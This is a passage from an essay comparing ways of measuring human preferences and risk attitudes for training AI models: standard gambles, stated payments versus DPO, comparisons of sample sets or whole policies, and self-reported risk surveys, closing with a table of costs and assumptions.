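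On held-out pairs, the model trained to predict payments had 56% lower squared error in predicting them than the model trained with ordinary DPO. This shows that the payments are not just noise. It is weaker evidence that comparisons lack the same information, because the DPO model was not trained to predict payments. A stricter test would first fit a curve that converts Bradley–Terry gaps into dollars. The Bradley–Terry model requires a logistic distribution for the noise in each comparison, but not for the true gaps across different pairs. The payments therefore don't contradict the model just because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve, although Whitfill and Slocum argue that they do.

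Their most direct experiment used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which policy they preferred overall. Training could only adjust the weight given to each policy. With payments, it favoured the labeller's preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments led to a correct choice 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%, with a tie counted as correct for both. DPO had only one label per prompt, so it could do little more than count which policy won more often. Payments could also show that one improvement outweighed two others.

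The gains in full training runs were less clear. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on payments produced the preferred response about as often as one trained with DPO, 51.6% against 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the test cases by payment, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on style, 66.7% against 55.6%, as one would expect if payments shift training toward substance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model trained on payments won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 and the DPO model won 3.8%, a difference of about ten wins over 500 prompts.

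In a simulation, Whitfill and Slocum treated a reward model's scores as the true utilities and gave their method the exact differences between them. The resulting policy had a mean reward 50% higher than DPO's. Exact differences are therefore valuable if they are differences in true utility, which they assumed here.

### From payments to gambles

A payment for a sure improvement reveals a vNM utility only if utility is linear in money, as Whitfill and Slocum assume. Suppose someone's utility for receiving output y and having m dollars is

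f(v(y) + m)

where v(y) is the output's value in dollars and f is any increasing function. This person will pay up to v(y′) − v(y) to replace y with y′, whatever f is. Their choices between gambles, however, depend on the average of f. Payments for sure outcomes therefore have the same limitation as comparisons of sure outcomes, with f in place of the unknown curve g.

Suppose two raters would both pay $2 to replace W with H and $1 to replace H with C. If the first rater's f is linear, that rater prefers a gamble between C and W to a certain H when the chance of C is above 67%. If the second rater's f is −e^(−z), where z is the total in dollars, the threshold is 91%.

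The second rater is implausible, though, because someone with that f would refuse any bet with an even chance of losing 70 cents, however large the prize. The best defence of the assumption is that a plausible f is nearly straight over a few dollars. But people often do refuse small bets, which weakens this defence. Khaw, Li and Woodford attribute these refusals to imprecise perception.

Linearity matters more when the stakes are high. Suppose a user would pay $5,000 to avoid losing their work and $50 for the extra disk space. If f is linear, the user accepts a thorough clean-up when the chance of losing the work is below 1.0%. If f is −e^(−z/2000), which describes someone who refuses any 50% chance of losing $1,400, whatever the possible gain, the limit is 0.2%. The two limits differ nearly fivefold, but both are far below the 24% limit from raw scores. Payments can therefore improve greatly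 on raw scores even when they don't measure vNM utility exactly.

Asking labellers how much they would pay puts all prompts on one scale, unlike standard gambles about a single prompt, because a dollar is worth the same to a labeller on a medical question as on a poem. But people cannot truthfully offer more than they can afford, so payments may understate the most serious harms, where lives or livelihoods are at stake.

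### Several samples, or a whole policy

Raters could judge a policy's randomness directly if they saw several of its outputs together. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to pairs of groups of outputs. It treats the probability of preferring one group as a function of the difference between the groups' average implicit rewards. If that function is logistic, this is Rater A's rule for lotteries.

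*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) instead follows Luce's rule and adds the worths in each set. For sets of equal size, this is Rater B's rule. Given one set containing C and W and another containing two copies of H, the averaging formula predicts that 37% of raters prefer the first set, and the summing formula predicts 61%. Both formulas are assumptions about raters, not findings. Luce's rule gives the chance that a rater's single favourite belongs to a set, which differs from whether the rater would like to receive a random member of it. A developer with real judgments of sets could test which formula fits better, using a version of the midpoint test.

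Group comparisons help with variety. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to pick random numbers, with evenly spread groups labelled as better. The group version of DPO gave a more even distribution than ordinary DPO on 80% of test prompts. For an image generator that portrayed people in various occupations, a diversity index rose from 0.283 to 0.353 for gender and from 0.447 to 0.516 for race. In another experiment, the group labelled as better came from a larger model. Groups helped there because averaging reduces label noise, and the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o relabelled the groups. People did not compare the groups in any of these experiments, so the results provide no evidence about anyone's attitude to risk.

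Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, asked people to compare whole systems. They point out that raters may prefer system X's output to system Y's more than half the time and still prefer Y as a system, if X sometimes fails catastrophically. In their method, each rater reads outputs from both systems and estimates the percentage chance that one is the better writer. Ninety crowdworkers read five stories from each of four sizes of GPT-3 and five by people. Their estimates recovered all five expected results, such as a preference for each model over the next smallest, while averages of ratings from 1 to 5 recovered two.

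The method doesn't assume expected utility, because raters can weigh good and bad outputs however they like. It also doesn't measure how strong a preference is, and five samples provide little information about rare failures. A rater who sees five samples has a 23% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of outputs, and a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1%. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure would take about 300 samples. In a test with image generators, raters who saw only one image from each system were surprisingly confident, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky attribute to raters not imagining how much the images could vary.

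Stating the failure rates avoids the need for so many samples. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) consider a developer who sends each request to one of several model versions at random. One version might give harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuse 15% of harmless requests, while another has rates of 0.9% and 3%. Stakeholders say only whether they accept a proposed mixture of versions, which they do when its expected utility reaches a private threshold.

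Yes-or-no answers of this kind can determine utilities. Suppose a user accepts a mixture of C and W if it contains at least 60% C, and a mixture of H and W if it contains at least 75% H. At these limits, both mixtures are only just acceptable, so 0.75 · u(H) = 0.6 · u(C), and u(H) is again 0.8. If the user answers without error, seven questions locate each limit to within one percentage point. Teh and Goldberg prove that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of versions.

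If a user accepts nothing but C every time, the answers can't show whether H is nearly as good as C or nearly as bad as W. Real stakeholders may also answer inconsistently near the limits of what they would accept. Teh and Goldberg extend their guarantees to answers that flip at random, but their experiments are synthetic.

Policy-level judgments also cover trade-offs between prompts, since each policy responds to every prompt. However, they are slow to collect. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two large models, and each decision gives little information about any particular output.

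### Asking people about risk

A developer could ask users how willing they are to take risks, or how they have behaved in the past, instead of having them choose among lotteries. Rethink Priorities argues that such self-reports and track records are more reliable than lottery choices. It suggests that, because the data are coarse, assigning users to a few preset risk classes may work better than learning each user's risk attitude.

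Studies of stability over time support the claim about reliability. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and finds that self-rated willingness to take risks and reports of how often people take them were much more stable than behavioural measures such as lottery choices. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* combined 39 measures into a general factor, which had a reliability of 0.85 when people repeated the tests six months later. Many behavioural tasks were less reliable, but the comparison favours the general factor because combining many measures averages out their errors. Lottery choices formed a separate factor, so they may capture something that general self-reports miss.

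In an experiment for *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, 254 people described risky decisions in their own lives and then rated a bolder and a more cautious reply from two language models. Their self-reports on a 30-question survey about risk predicted which kind of reply they preferred, but their choices among lotteries, some of which paid real money, did not. In a second experiment, neither measure predicted how risky people's advice to others was.

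Ellis and Huang provide the main evidence on the other side. Their participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and also wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given the choices matched 74% of the person's decisions in a new set of 13 pairs, compared with 71% for an agent given the instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the person. Choices from two well-chosen lottery pairs were as informative as the written instructions. When a language model wrote the instructions from the person's choices, the match rate was 73%, which suggests that people struggled to put their preferences into words. Participants also had trouble telling which agent served them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which was not significantly more than chance.

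These results conflict less than they appear to because the studies tested different kinds of prediction. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict similar lottery choices in the same session, while the advice experiment tested which measure carried over to a different kind of decision. Written instructions also differ from a validated survey. The survey result is more relevant to a policy that gives advice, but nobody appears to have tested whether either measure predicts when a user wants a hedged answer.

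Rethink Priorities lists several drawbacks of asking users about their attitude to risk. Users may not know their attitude or how to describe it, may remember unusual events best, and may present themselves favourably. Models also tend to apply an instruction too broadly, which is a problem when a user takes risks with restaurants but is careful with files.

Self-reports also need to be calibrated before they can be placed on the utility scale. If a user rates their willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10, the developer still can't tell whether they would give up H for a 60% chance of C or would need a 90% chance. The developer could offer standard gambles to a sample of users at each rating and assign each risk class the average threshold of its sampled users. New users would then only need to answer the survey.

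### What each kind of data offers

| Data | What it can determine | Cost | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gambles over outputs | Spacing between outputs for a prompt | Three outputs to read, and about 200 choices per threshold | Raters take stated chances at face value |
| Payments | Differences in value, on one scale for all prompts | About 6–10% more time per comparison | Utility is linear in money, and people would pay what they say |
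| Sets of samples or whole policies | Which distribution people prefer, including any taste for variety | Many outputs to read per judgment | The samples or stated rates include the failures that matter |
| Self-reports | Which users are more cautious than others | A short survey per user | A general attitude applies to the outputs in question |

The standard gamble is the natural starting point because it is the only method that measures the quantity expected reward requires without going through money or a general trait. A developer could choose 20 kinds of task, including some with rare disasters, and measure three thresholds for each. At 200 choices per threshold, this would take 12,000 judgments, about half as many as Whitfill and Slocum collected. The developer could then use payments to set the weights between tasks. As a check, raters could compare a policy trained on the resulting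 utilities with one trained on raw scores, based on each policy's measured rates of correct, hedged and wrong answers.
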